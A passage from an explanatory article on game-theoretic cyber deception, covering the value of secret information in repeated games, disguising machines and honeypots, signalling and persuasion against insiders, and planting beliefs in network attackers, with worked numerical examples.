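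The other half shows that a defender can make only limited use of a secret. An attacker that updates by Bayes' rule expects its belief tomorrow to equal its belief today, which makes the belief a martingale. If the belief starts at *p*, the expected squares of its changes add up to at most *p*(1 − *p*), however many rounds the game lasts, because it must stay between 0 and 1. At even odds this limit is 1/4. Revealing the mode at once moves the belief by 1/2, and the square of that change is the full 1/4. The signal in the gateway game moves the belief by 1/4, which uses only 1/16.

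The defender's gain from its knowledge in any round is limited by how far the attacker's belief moves. If the attacker plays its best reply to its current belief, the defender earns at most u at that belief plus M times the expected change in belief, where M is the largest payoff in absolute size. Large changes can happen only rarely, so in most rounds the defender earns little more than u at the attacker's current belief. Those beliefs average to the prior, so the average of u over them is at most cav u(*p*).

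An attacker that follows this recipe has to know the defender's strategy to update its belief. In 1975, Kohlberg used a theorem by Blackwell to work out another method, described by Renault, that doesn't require this knowledge. The attacker keeps a running score of what the defender would have earned in each mode and sets a ceiling for each score. When the scores exceed their ceilings, the attacker acts as if its belief in each mode were proportional to the amount by which that mode's score exceeds its ceiling. In the alarm game at even odds, both ceilings are 1/4. If only the score for mode A is too high, the attacker attacks server 2, where the company can earn nothing in mode A.

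An even simpler rule works in the gateway game. The attacker tosses a coin to choose between server 2 and the gateway after seeing setting 1, and between server 1 and the gateway after seeing setting 2. As long as the company leaves the setting alone, it averages exactly 1 in either mode. Changing from setting 1 to setting 2 lowers its payoff that day by 2 in mode A and raises it by 2 in mode B, and changing back does the opposite. Since the changes alternate, all but at most one cancel out, so over N days the company's average can exceed 1 by at most 2/N.

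This rule also explains why the company can be trusted to stick to its planned odds. Against this rule, both settings earn the company 1 in both modes, so even when it knows it is in mode A, it gains nothing by choosing one setting more often than planned. Forges points out that such incentive conditions hold almost automatically in zero-sum games. In other games they are harder to meet, because a defender who randomises between two signals in some mode must be indifferent between them. The problem doesn't arise in Bayesian persuasion, a later theory that uses the same envelope, because the sender fixes the signal's odds before learning the mode.

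### Campaigns of limited length

Real campaigns end, and over N rounds the defender can do better than the long-run value. Writing v_N(*p*) for the average payoff per round when both sides play N rounds as well as possible, the proof gives

cav u(*p*) ≤ v_N(*p*) ≤ cav u(*p*) + (M / √N) · Σ √(*p*(θ)(1 − *p*(θ))), summed over all modes θ.

With two modes at even odds, the sum equals 1 and the error is at most M/√N, so in the alarm game 400 days are enough to bring the value within 0.05 of 1/4.

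The bound is very loose for short games. Calculated backward from the last day, the value of the alarm game is 0.5 for one day, 0.375 for two and 0.333 for three, while the bound allows values up to 1.25, 0.96 and 0.83. The best two-day plan is to toss a coin on the first day and use the secret on the second, when the attacker has no time left to exploit what it sees. A defender that expects an intruder to leave soon should therefore be more willing to use its knowledge than the long-run theory implies, especially towards the end. Renault notes that v_N never rises as N grows, so the value is at least cav u for a campaign of any length.

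In some games the advantage does fade as slowly as 1/√N. Renault gives an example due to Mertens and Zamir. In mode A, the informed player's payoffs are 3 and −1 in the top row and −3 and 1 in the bottom row. In mode B, they are 2 and −2 in the top row and −2 and 2 in the bottom row. Both u and the long-run value are 0 for every prior, but at even odds the value of N rounds is close to 0.4/√N, which is still 0.04 after 100 rounds. *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015) examines how the gap between the N-round and long-run values depends on the players' options in games where u is always 0.

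Discounting, where later rounds count for less, also favours the informed player but makes exact answers hard to work with. Mayberry showed in 1967 that when the current round carries between two thirds and all of the total weight, the value of the alarm game, as a function of *p*, has a kink at every rational number. If the defender is impatient, a designer should probably settle for a numerical approximation.

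### Choosing the odds

So far we have assumed that chance sets the prior. A defender who configures the system can choose the prior, and the best choice is the one where cav u is highest. In the alarm game, either mode is worth 0 once the attacker knows it, so a company gains nothing from installing the alarm in a place the attacker can discover. If the company decides by a secret coin toss, the alarm is worth 1/4 a day.

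The highest point of cav u is also the highest point of u, because pulling a string over a curve does not raise its peak. A designer who can choose the odds freely therefore never needs a partial signal. In the gateway game, the company can make server 1 the honeypot with probability 3/4, run setting 1 every day whatever the layout, and get a payoff of 1 without revealing anything. Signals are useful when something else fixes the odds. For example, if maintenance forces the company to use the two layouts equally often, the signal recovers everything the company would otherwise lose because of the fixed odds.

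Modes usually differ in cost as well. If mode θ costs c(θ) per round, the designer should choose the probabilities that maximise

u(*p*) − Σ *p*(θ)c(θ), summed over all modes θ.

Suppose keeping the alarm on server 1 costs c more per day than keeping it on server 2. The best probability for mode A is (1 − c)/2, which gives the company a net value of (1 − c)²/4. If c is 0.2, the company should use mode A 40% of the time, for a net value of 0.16. If c is 1 or more, it should never use mode A.

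In the gateway game, by contrast, the best probability for mode A is exactly 1/4 if A is the more expensive layout by any amount up to 4 a round, because u has a sharp peak there. The honeypot example has a similar corner. If a honeypot costs up to 15 more to run than a production server, on the same scale as the attacker's gain of 10, the company should make one address in three real, which is just enough honeypots to make attacking pointless. A designer can therefore use rough cost estimates when the peak is sharp, but has to adjust the odds whenever costs change if the curve is a smooth arch.

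### Whether the attacker should know the odds

In a zero-sum game, the defender loses nothing if the attacker learns the odds of each mode, and committing to those odds doesn't help it either. Renault explains this using the dual game, in which the informed player secretly picks the mode and an amount that depends on the mode is subtracted from its payoff. The value of the dual game is the maximum, over all odds *p*, of the ordinary game's value minus the average amount subtracted. The player would get the same value by publicly committing to the best odds.

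The alarm game with the extra cost of 0.2 shows why. The attacker's best strategy there limits the company to 0.36 a day in mode A and 0.16 in mode B. Subtracting the cost from mode A leaves 0.16 in both modes, so the company gains nothing by departing from 40%. The attacker doesn't receive the money, but the argument still holds because the attacker can't change the cost.

With other payoffs, commitment can greatly increase what the defender gets. A small game from lecture slides by Shah (2018) shows this if we treat the defender's two actions as modes. Each cell gives the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

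| | Attacker plays Left | Attacker plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Mode Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Mode Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up always gives the defender 1 more than Down. An attacker who cannot observe the defender's odds of playing each will expect Up and play Left, and the defender gets 1. If the defender can commit to Down and the attacker knows it, the attacker plays Right and the defender gets 2. The defender does better still by committing to play Down slightly more than half the time, because the attacker still plays Right and the defender averages about 2.5.

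The promise has to be credible, because on any given day the defender would rather be in mode Up. The attacker also has to know about the promise. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* identifies this as the foundational assumption of the Stackelberg approach, which has been applied in programs at Los Angeles airport and for the US Federal Air Marshals. In many situations, however, the defender cannot be sure that attackers have observed its random strategy.

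*Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) compares disguising patrol units with revealing them and committing to a probability of patrolling each district. In its example, a police station has one or two units with equal probability and three districts to protect. The station loses 12 from an unprotected attack in district A or B and 2 from one in district C, and the attacker gains the same amount. If a station with two units reveals both and commits to patrol probabilities, it loses 1.5 on average. If it disguises one, the attacker cannot tell whether it faces one unit or two and keeps attacking A or B. The two units stop every attack there, so the station loses nothing. A station with one unit loses 6 either way.

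Guo and colleagues then let the station gain 8 from catching an attacker in district C, which makes the game no longer zero-sum. The two-unit station now earns 0.5 from public commitment, because it can draw the attacker to C, but still earns 0 from disguise. They also proved that in zero-sum games of this type, secrecy does at least as well as public commitment for every number of units. Their public option always reveals both the number of units and the patrol odds, so the comparison doesn't cover a defender that publishes the odds of its modes and hides only which mode was drawn. That defender might do better than it would with either secrecy or public commitment in a game that is far from zero-sum.

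### What the theorem assumes

In the alarm game, the secret is worth only 1/4 because the attacker can see which server the analyst watched. If the attacker could not see this and had no other clue, the company could watch the server with the alarm every day and average 1/2 for ever. The theorem still holds when actions are hidden, provided "non-revealing" covers any behaviour that gives the attacker the same signals in every mode, even if the underlying actions differ. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) states the result in this form. Hiding the defender's actions can also slow the attacker down. Renault reports that the defender's extra gain over N rounds may shrink only like 1/N^(1/3), compared with 1/√N when actions are visible.

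Letting the attacker see its payoffs has the opposite effect. Suppose the attacker can hear the alarm. A catch on server 1 can happen only in mode A, so the company can hide mode A only by never watching server 1, and mode B only by never watching server 2. It cannot do both while following the same schedule in both modes, so no non-revealing play exists. By convention, u is then minus infinity everywhere except at the two ends, where the attacker knows the mode and u is 0. The string stretches from end to end at 0, and the secret is worth nothing in the long run. The assumption about whether the attacker sees its payoffs is critical for honeypots, because an intruder that can test whether stolen records are genuine sees its own payoff.

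The theorem also assumes the mode is fixed. If the mode changes at random between rounds and only the defender sees the changes, the game still has a value, but it is often hard to compute. In the alarm game, the value rises from 0.25 to 0.4 if the alarm stays where it is each night with probability two thirds.

Both sides must agree on the prior, and the defender must know what the attacker believes. Sorin and Zamir (1985) constructed a game in which chance also picks the prior and tells only the attacker, and Renault reports that this game has no long-run value. A game can also lack a long-run value when the attacker has secrets of its own, such as which exploits it owns. *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012) credits this result to Aumann and Maschler. In an example by Mertens and Zamir, the row player can guarantee itself only −1/4, while the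 other player can only guarantee holding the row player to 0. A cautious designer should plan on the lower figure.

*The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) extends the result from long-run average payoffs to a broad class of payoffs that depend only on how play goes in the long run. It shows that the most the defender, as the informed player, can guarantee is still the concave envelope of the non-revealing value.

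The theorem assumes that the same attacker plays the same table in every round, and of its assumptions this one fits network security least well. An intruder moving from a public web server towards a critical asset faces a different situation at each step, and may need to succeed only once. The theorem better describes an attacker who comes back daily, or many attackers who share what they learn. If every attacker is new and doesn't know what earlier attackers learned, each day is a separate one-round game. The company with the silent alarm could then watch the right server every day and earn 1/2, twice the long-run value.

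## Choosing what the attacker sees

Intruders usually scan a network before they attack it. A scanning tool such as Nmap sends requests to each machine and works out from the replies which operating system and services the machine runs. The defender controls many of those replies, so it can influence what the attacker believes about the network before the attack begins.

*Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (Schlenker, Thakoor and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an attacker whose only exploit works on the web server NGINX. One machine in the network runs NGINX and two run a different web server. If all three report their real software, the attacker can find the target with one scan. If all three report the same software, the attacker may have to try the exploit on each of them, which takes time and gives the defender more chances to notice.

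### Disguise with limits

The Cyber Deception Game gives every machine a true configuration, which determines what a successful attack is worth, and an observed configuration, which is what a scan shows. The defender decides how many machines of each true configuration to show under each observed configuration. Some machines cannot be shown under certain observed configurations. Every disguise has a cost, and the total must stay within a budget.

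The attacker cannot distinguish machines that share a look, so it picks a look and attacks one of the machines behind it at random. If n(f, g) machines of true configuration f have look g, and U(f) is what such a machine is worth to the attacker, then attacking look g brings an average of

Σ n(f, g) · U(f) / Σ n(f, g), with both sums over all f.

The game is zero-sum, so the defender tries to make the highest of these averages as low as possible. It must choose one fixed assignment of looks. Schlenker and colleagues rule out random assignments because administrators rarely reconfigure a network, and the attacker therefore sees a static view of it.

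The model has two kinds of attacker. A powerful attacker knows the whole table of n(f, g), perhaps from an insider, but doesn't know which machine is which. A naive attacker ranks the looks in a fixed order whatever the defender does, for example by using a public database of known vulnerabilities.

Suppose a company has three machines, worth 10, 4 and 1 to an attacker. If each shows its true configuration, the attacker chooses the machine worth 10. If all three look the same, the attacker chooses one at random and gains 5 on average.

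A powerful attacker can always get at least 5 here. The average over all the machines is 5, so no matter how the defender divides them among looks, at least one group averages 5 or more. Giving every machine the same look holds the attacker to 5, so it is optimal whenever it is possible. Using several looks does equally well if every group has the same average.

The defender therefore has a problem to solve only when disguises are limited. Suppose the machine worth 4 has a look that it cannot change and the others cannot copy. The defender's best option is to make the other two alike, which gives the attacker 5.5. (If the others could copy that look, all three could share it and the attacker would get 5.) If instead the machine worth 1 cannot blend in, the attacker gets 7, because the defender can no longer use its least valuable machine to disguise the others. A honeypot is even better for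 this purpose. If all three machines look alike, adding a honeypot with the same look, worth −5 to the attacker, lowers the average from 5 to 2.5.

Limits like these are common in practice. Thakoor, Tambe and colleagues (2019) point out in *General-Sum Cyber Deception Games under Partial Attacker Valuation Information* that some disguises would interfere with legitimate users, and that tools for hiding a machine's operating system typically slow the machine down.

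### Finding a good assignment

Schlenker and colleagues give an example with two looks and three machines, worth 10, 0 and 6. The machine worth 10 can have only the first look and the machine worth 6 only the second, while the worthless machine can have either. If the worthless machine has the first look, the average values for the two looks are 5 and 6, so the attacker gets 6. If it has the second, the averages are 10 and 3, so the attacker gets 10. With three machines, the defender can compare the two options, but the number of options grows exponentially with the number of machines.

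Schlenker and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The proof uses the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. For example, four machines might be worth 5, 4, 3 and 2 to an attacker, who loses 7 by attacking either of two honeypots. Each honeypot has a different fixed look, and the four machines can copy either one. The defender can hold the attacker's expected gain to 0 only by splitting the machines into two groups worth 7 each, 5 with 2 and 4 with 3. A fast method for every disguise problem would therefore also solve every partition problem quickly.

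The problem can be solved exactly as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers and all constraints are linear. The attacker's payoff u, multiplied by the number of machines behind a look, must be at least the total value of those machines. This constraint is not linear, because it multiplies u by the yes-or-no variables that assign machines to looks. The program therefore replaces each product with a new variable and adds inequalities that force this variable to equal u when the machine is assigned to the look and 0 otherwise.

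Their faster alternative is a greedy algorithm. It puts the machines in random order and gives each in turn the look that keeps the attacker's best average so far as low as possible, provided the budget can still cover the rest. In the example with 10, 0 and 6, this fails if the order is 6, 0, 10. The algorithm gives the worthless machine the same look as the 6, which lowers that average to 3, and then has no other worthless machine to hide the 10 behind. In this example, the algorithm finds the best answer for two in three random orders, so a few reshuffles are almost always enough. In larger networks, a bad order can give a result worse than the best by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of machines.

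Schlenker and colleagues tested the algorithm on random networks, using 1,000 shuffles for each and 30 networks of each size.

| Number of looks | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 machines: networks solved optimally, out of 30 | 30 | 29 | 29 | 29 | 25 |
| 20 machines: networks solved optimally, out of 30 | 30 | 28 | 17 | 12 | 9 |
| 20 machines: average extra loss | 0% | 0.03% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 3.2% |

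In a separate test with 15 machines and 10 to 20 looks, the greedy algorithm finished in under a second every time, while the exact program's running time rose steeply with the number of looks. The greedy algorithm's extra loss was between 1.8% and 3.4%. Errors in estimating what each machine is worth to an attacker would probably matter more.

### Attackers who trust the look, and attackers who want something else

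A defender facing a naive attacker can do much better than giving every machine the same look. If the attacker always targets machines that look like database servers, the company can give that look to the machine worth 1 and a plain look to the other two, and it loses only 1.

With no budget limit, Schlenker and colleagues can compute the best such display quickly. Their algorithm goes through the looks from most to least attractive and, for each one, assumes the attacker will choose it. It checks that every machine can avoid the more attractive looks, then assigns the chosen look to the machines that must have it and any others that lower its average value. With a budget, the problem becomes NP-hard again, because moving the most value out of the attractive look without exceeding the budget is a knapsack problem.

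They also tested each display against the attacker it wasn't designed for. The display designed for a naive attacker did significantly worse than the robust one against a powerful attacker, except in networks of five machines. The robust display missed most of what the defender could have gained against a naive attacker.

Making machines look the same can also be a mistake if the attacker and defender value them differently, as Thakoor and colleagues note. Suppose an attacker values a payroll server at 6 and a design archive at 4, while the company would lose 2 from an attack on the server and 10 from an attack on the archive. If both show their true configurations, the attacker chooses the server and the company loses 2. If they look the same, the company loses 6 on average.

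When an attacker is indifferent between options, a defender that can randomise can adjust the odds slightly so that the attacker chooses the option the defender prefers. A defender that has to choose a fixed assignment may not be able to do this, so Thakoor and colleagues assume that an indifferent attacker picks whatever hurts the defender most.

### Hiding features instead of faking them

Listing whole configurations soon becomes impractical, because real machines have hundreds of attributes and the number of combinations grows exponentially. In *Learning Generative Deception Strategies in Combinatorial Masking Games*, Wu, Kamhoua and colleagues (2021) instead describe each machine as a list of features, such as its operating system, applications, version numbers and open ports. The defender can mask features but not fake them. Wu and colleagues consider masking often easier. A later section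 covers experiments on how people respond to masking.

The attacker sees the visible features and which ones the defender has masked. It then picks one exploit and uses it against every machine at once, compromising all those that meet the exploit's requirements. Camouflage therefore works differently than in the Cyber Deception Game, where a worthless machine protects a valuable one because the attacker may waste its attack on the worthless one. Here the attacker loses nothing when the exploit also runs against machines it cannot break into.

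Suppose a machine worth 10 is equally likely to run version A, B or C of a program. One exploit works on A, another on B, and none on C. If the version is visible, the attacker succeeds two times in three and averages 6.67. If the defender always masks it, the attacker has to guess and averages 3.33. The attacker still averages 3.33 if the defender masks only A and B, since knowing that a machine runs C doesn't help. If masking a machine adds 1 to the defender's loss, masking only A and B lowers the average total loss from 4.33 to 4.

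In this model, these savings are the only reason to make the mask depend on the machine. If masking were free, the defender would do best to mask every feature of every machine, because extra information can never lower the average payoff of an attacker that uses it well. When each masked feature added 0.05 to the defender's loss, Wu and colleagues found that ignoring the true configuration raised that loss, often by more than 25%.

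A linear program gives the exact solution, but its size grows exponentially with the number of features. Wu and colleagues start with a few of the attacker's strategies, solve the smaller program, add the attacker's best reply to the solution, and repeat until nothing changes. With six features, this method still took 64 seconds.

Their faster method represents both players as neural networks. The defender's network takes the true configuration and some random numbers, which make its strategy mixed, and produces a mask. The attacker's network takes what the attacker can see and produces a probability for each exploit. Training alternates between the two, improving each against the other. With six features, the method took 1.9 seconds and led to an average loss of 1.04, compared with 1.01 for the exact solution. Its running time hardly changed between 20 and 80 features, while a greedy method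 that added one mask at a time could not handle more than 50. The networks could be checked against the exact solution only on very small problems, so nobody knows how close to optimal they are on large ones.

In a case study with 20 features and 19 exploits, the trained defender always masked the operating system, which every exploit depended on, and the application that the most exploits targeted. It never masked a port that no exploit used. On average, the attacker chose one exploit 86% of the time. That exploit needed only one operating system, in any version, and one port. Masking pushes attackers towards exploits with few requirements, so a defender that uses it should first patch the flaws those exploits use.

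### Honeypots that pose as servers, and servers that pose as honeypots

So far the defender has fixed its disguises in advance. In a signalling game, the defender knows what each machine is when it chooses how the machine looks, and it has not committed to a policy. Schlenker and colleagues cite a 2011 model by Carroll and Grosu in which the defender answers a scan by signalling that a machine is either real or a honeypot. Either signal can be false, since a company can disguise a honeypot as a real machine or add the telltale features of a honeypot to a production server to scare attackers away.

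The payoffs from the opening example show which patterns can last. The attacker gets 10 for attacking a production server and −5 for attacking a honeypot, so the threshold is one third. The defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's, minus the cost of any disguise.

In a pooling equilibrium, both kinds of machine look the same. Suppose half of the machines are honeypots, disguise is free, and every machine looks like a production server. The attacker attacks and gets an average payoff of 2.5. The defender would like to save a production server by making it look like a honeypot, so the equilibrium lasts only if the attacker would also attack a machine that looked like a honeypot. It would do so if it believed such a machine had more than a one in three chance of being a production server in disguise. The equilibrium therefore depends on what the attacker would believe about an appearance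 it never sees.

In a separating equilibrium, production servers and honeypots look different, so the attacker can tell them apart. Leaving both undisguised can be an equilibrium only if making a production server look like a honeypot costs the defender at least 10, the loss it would prevent, and making a honeypot look like a production server costs at least 5, the gain it would bring. Disguising each as the other cannot be an equilibrium. The attacker would learn to attack whatever looked like a honeypot, and the defender could then protect a production server by removing its disguise.

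If disguise has a moderate cost, both players randomize. Suppose that half of the machines are honeypots, that disguising a production server as a honeypot costs 4, and that disguising a honeypot as a production server costs too much to be worthwhile. In equilibrium, the defender disguises half of its production servers. The attacker attacks every machine that looks like a production server and 60% of those that look like honeypots. Its average payoff is 2.5, compared with 5 if no machines were disguised.

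The defender's average loss falls from 5 to 3.5, but its production servers are no better off. An undisguised server loses 10. Disguising one costs 4 and leaves a 60% chance of losing 10, so the average loss is still 10. All of the improvement comes from the honeypots, which now attract attacks because some of the machines that look like honeypots are production servers.

### Disguises that leak

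Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu extended the signalling game to an attacker who gathers evidence about what a machine really is. Suppose every machine looks like a production server, half are honeypots, and the attacker has a test for honeypots. The test flags 60% of the honeypots and, by mistake, 10% of the production servers. A flagged machine has a one in seven chance of being a production server, so the attacker leaves. If the test doesn't flag the machine, that chance is 69%, and the attacker attacks. Using the test raises the attacker's average payoff from 2.5 to 3.5.

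Suppose the defender adds some honeypot quirks to its production servers, so that the test flags 40% of them too. After a flag, the probability of a production server is 40%, still above one third, so the attacker attacks regardless of the test result and its average payoff returns to 2.5. With these payoffs and even odds, a flag is useless to the attacker once production servers trigger it at least half as often as honeypots do. The defender does not need a perfect disguise, and making the real machines look suspicious may be easier than removing every flaw from the decoys.

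In *Application and Value of Deception*, Hespanha works out in general when a rational attacker should ignore what it sees. In the chapter's example, an air strike, the attacker chooses between two targets and the defender divides three defensive units between them. The attacker's loss is 0 if it meets no units, c₁ for one, c₂ for two and 1 for three. The defender can leave one unit uncamouflaged, hoping the attacker will notice it and go to the other target.

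If the attacker sees only what the defender chooses to show, it can ignore what it sees and toss a coin, so the defender gains nothing by showing anything. If the attacker has its own sensors, whether the defender gains from showing anything depends on whether two camouflaged units are at least as likely to be noticed as one unit in plain view. Hespanha calls sensors that meet this condition trustworthy.

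| Sensors | Cost of meeting units | What the attacker should do |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | Any | Attack the target that appears undefended |
| Not trustworthy | c₁ + c₂ at least 1 | Ignore the sensors and toss a coin |
| Not trustworthy | c₁ + c₂ below 1 | Sometimes follow the sensors, sometimes toss a coin |

An example with invented numbers shows how much the sensors can help the attacker. Let c₁ be 0.4 and c₂ be 0.8, so that an attacker who chooses by coin toss has an average cost of 0.6. If its sensors detect two camouflaged units 60% of the time and one visible unit 50% of the time, following them lowers the cost only to 0.58, because the defender shows a unit at the weaker target to mislead the attacker. If the detection rates are 30% and 80% instead, the sensors don't lower the cost at all.

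The last row of the table covers defences that are too weak when split. To mislead the attacker about which target is stronger, the defender has to place two units at one and one at the other. If c₁ is 0.2 and c₂ is 0.5, the defender would often rather put all three units in one place, so it bluffs less and the sensors regain some value. With detection rates of 30% for two camouflaged units, 80% for one visible unit and 40% for three camouflaged ones, the attacker should follow its sensors about 55% of the time. Its average cost is then 0.39, compared with 0.5 if it always tossed a coin. An attacker facing a network should likewise give more weight to a clue if faking it would force the defender to weaken its real defences.

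### Committing to a signalling rule

Bayesian persuasion, in which the sender commits in advance to the odds of its signals, comes from a 2011 paper by Kamenica and Gentzkow. In *STARDIS*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this commitment to distinguish persuasion from cheap talk, in which the sender can send any message without penalty. They apply persuasion to satellites, which have too little computing power to run thorough intrusion detection all the time. An efficient schedule of checks is predictable, so an attacker who intercepts the satellite's radio reports could strike between checks. Their design therefore follows a signalling rule for those reports and limits how far the signals may distort the information.

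*Duplicity Games for Deception Design with an Application to Insider Threat Mitigation* (Huang and Zhu, 2020) applies persuasion to employees who misuse their access. Selfish insiders break rules to save time or effort, while adversarial ones want to steal or sabotage. The company cannot tell them apart. Each cell below lists the company's payoff and then the insider's. Both payoffs are 0 if the insider stays away.

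| | Enters a production server | Enters a honeypot |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish insider | 1 / 1 | −0.3 / −0.3 |
| Adversarial insider | −0.9 / 0.9 | 1 / −1 |

Huang and Zhu estimate from a database of incidents that 32% of these insiders are selfish and 68% adversarial. They leave out careless insiders, who don't notice signals. An adversarial insider enters a machine if the probability that it is a honeypot is below 47%, and a selfish one if it is below 77%.

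Suppose the company has 80 honeypots and 20 production servers, and an insider considers each machine once. If all the machines look the same, both types of insider stay away and the company gets 0. If the company labels every machine truthfully, both types enter the production servers, and the company loses 5.8 in total on average.

The company does best by making 18 of the honeypots look like production servers and openly labelling the other 62 as honeypots. Of the 38 machines that now look like production servers, 47% are honeypots. An adversarial insider expects to break even by entering one, and a nineteenth disguised honeypot would give it a reason to stay away. Selfish insiders still enter, and the company gains 4.7. As in the previous section, the best rule comes from a concave envelope, and it never needs more signals than there are kinds of machine.

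With these numbers, the company has to commit to its disguises. The 18 disguised honeypots catch only selfish insiders, because adversarial ones stay away, and the company loses 0.3 with each catch. An administrator who looked at the honeypots one by one would want to label them honestly to stop the false alarms. But once insiders expected this, the adversarial ones would enter everything that looked like a production server, and the company would be back to losing 5.8. The company can make its commitment more credible by letting software decide how each system looks and by not judging each honeypot by what it catches.

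Partial disclosure works here because part of the audience has the same interests as the company. Huang and Zhu proved that the best rule reveals nothing when the user's interests are directly opposed to the defender's and everything when they are aligned. The gateway game in the previous section called for a partial signal even though it was zero-sum, because the defender there also had to choose a setting that suited the mode. With this mix of insiders, if fewer than 47% of the machines are honeypots, no rule does better than revealing nothing.

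Averaged over all shares of honeypots and all mixes of insiders, the best signalling rule raised the company's payoff by 35.6%. Huang and Zhu also let the company misreport its share of honeypots. Combining misreporting with the best rule raised the average payoff by 59.3% compared with using no signalling rule, but only because the insiders in the model believe the report. Without the rule, a false report sometimes left the company worse off.

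### Planting a belief

Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, ask what a defender should do if it cannot fully hide its defences. The attacker is already somewhere in the network and moves towards a critical asset, one machine at a time, until the defender returns. The defender places a few sensors, which always catch an attacker that reaches them. Kouam and Rass compare an attacker that sees where the sensors are, one that considers every placement equally likely, and one whose belief the defender has shaped by deliberately leaking information.

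Planting a belief provably never leaves the defender worse off than full exposure. The defender can always use the placement that is best against a fully informed attacker, and an attacker with a mistaken belief cannot choose a better route against that placement than a fully informed one would. Planting a belief is strictly better if a small change in the attacker's belief would make it switch routes and the defender could exploit the switch with a different placement. Kouam and Rass describe full secrecy as the best case for the defender, but they do not prove how it compares with planted beliefs.

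Their small example network suggests that the ranking depends on how the attacker treats the leak. The attacker can take one of two short routes, through machine B or machine C, and reaches the asset 80% of the time if it meets no sensor. A longer route works 35% of the time. The defender has one sensor. (In the paper's version of the calculation, the attacker takes the route it believes is better protected. The figures here assume that it avoids that route.)

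If the attacker can see the sensor, it takes the other short route and succeeds 80% of the time. If it knows nothing and picks a short route at random, a sensor on B cuts its success to 40%. The defender could also put the sensor on B and leak signs that it is on C. An attacker that believes the leak goes through B and never succeeds. One that ignores the leak and picks at random still succeeds 40% of the time, and one that suspects a bluff goes through C and succeeds 80% of the time. The false leak therefore beats secrecy only if attackers are more likely to believe it than to do the opposite of what it suggests. In Kouam and Rass's model, attackers always believe the leak.

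On some networks the attacker's belief hardly matters. Kouam and Rass tested their methods on the attack routes of a mobile industrial robot, most of which pass through a few bottlenecks. The best sensor placement was the same for all three attackers, and five sensors cut the attacker's chance of success to 2.5%, compared with 16.7% when the defender guarded the shortest routes. On a test system with many alternative routes, the best placement differed between the three attackers. Five well-placed sensors cut the chance of success to 9% there, compared with 27.5% for guarding the shortest routes. It therefore makes sense to look for bottlenecks before working on leaks.

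### Whether a known policy can deceive

Many of these models assume that the attacker knows the defender's policy, which seems to defeat the purpose. Hespanha similarly calls models with an announced policy "clearly the wrong framework for deception", because a human leader's first thought would be to announce a false one.

The objection is right that a defender cannot, on average, mislead an attacker that knows the policy and updates its beliefs soundly. But uncertainty helps the defender even when the attacker holds no false beliefs. In the example with three machines, making them look identical limits even a powerful attacker to 5. Hespanha's own games also support this, since both sides are fully rational and the defender still shows units at the weaker target. Doing so can make the attacker's sensors useless even though the attacker expects the trick.

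The table compares three ways to display those machines. In the third, the machine worth 1 looks like a database server, an attractive target, and the other two look plain.

| Display | Loss if the attacker knows the policy | Loss if it always attacks the attractive look |
|---|---|---|
| True configurations, with the 10 looking most attractive | 10 | 10 |
| All the same | 5 | 5 |
| Only the machine worth 1 looks attractive | 7 | 1 |

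If the company makes all its machines look the same, it loses 5 whether or not the attacker knows the policy. Using the cheapest machine as bait reduces the loss if the attacker trusts what it sees, but raises it to 7 if the attacker learns what the company has done. The bait gives a lower average loss only if more than a third of attackers trust what they see. A company that cannot estimate that share should make its machines look the same.

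## Computing how to act without giving the mode away

A defender cannot work out its best action in one mode without also deciding how it would act in the others. How well an action works depends on what the attacker will believe after seeing it. By Bayes' rule, that belief depends on how often the defender takes that action in each mode.

Suppose the silent alarm game lasts two days, at even odds. If the attacker infers nothing from where the analyst sits, the company should watch the server with the alarm on both days. An attacker that works out where the alarm is from the analyst's position will attack the other server on the second day. Against that attacker, the company does better to watch the server without the alarm on the first day, because the attacker will then attack the server with the alarm on the second. Once the attacker expects this trick, watching the server with the alarm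 on the first day is better again. A designer who alternately corrects the company's actions and the attacker's beliefs can repeat this cycle forever.

### A linear program that plans the belief

*Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) computes the actions and the beliefs together. In its zero-sum game, one of several assets is real and the rest are decoys. The mode θ is the identity of the real asset, which is drawn at random and known only to the defender. At each step the defender adds resources to one asset, real or decoy, while the attacker moves across a map towards the asset it thinks is real. The attacker sees every allocation but not the payoffs.

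For a single stage, let b(θ) be the attacker's belief and π(d | θ) the probability that the defender takes action d in mode θ. The program works with their product:

z(θ, d) = b(θ) · π(d | θ).

This is the probability that the mode is θ and the defender takes action d. The defender chooses the z's, none of them negative, to make a number ℓ as large as possible, subject to two sets of constraints:

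Σ z(θ, d) = b(θ) for every mode θ, summed over all d;

ℓ ≤ Σ z(θ, d) · r(a, d, θ) for every attacker action a, summed over all θ and d.

Here r is the defender's payoff. The value ℓ cannot exceed the average payoff against any attacker action, so it is the payoff the defender can guarantee.

In the alarm game at even odds, the z's for each mode must add up to 1/2. The company scores only when the analyst and the attacker both choose the server with the alarm, so the second set of constraints becomes ℓ ≤ z(A, 1) for an attack on server 1 and ℓ ≤ z(B, 2) for an attack on server 2. Setting z(A, 1) and z(B, 2) to 1/2 gives ℓ = 1/2, the value of a single day. Dividing each z by the belief gives the policy of always watching the server with the alarm.

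Adding a second day makes the problem nonlinear, because the payoff then contains the product of the two days' policies, and both are unknown. Pan and colleagues therefore treat this product as one variable, the probability that the mode is θ and the defender takes action d on the first day and d′ on the second. Summed over d′, these variables must equal the first day's z(θ, d) times the probability of the attacker's move from one position to the next. This constraint is linear. The program does not calculate the attacker's new belief, because the ratios between the z's for the different modes already give it.

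For two days of the alarm game, let x be the probability that the mode is A and the analyst watches server 1 on the first day, and let the plan for mode B mirror it. The first day guarantees x. An attacker that then sees the analyst at server 1 faces weights of x for mode A and 1/2 − x for mode B, and the second day adds the smaller of the two. The same holds if it sees the analyst at server 2, so the two days together guarantee

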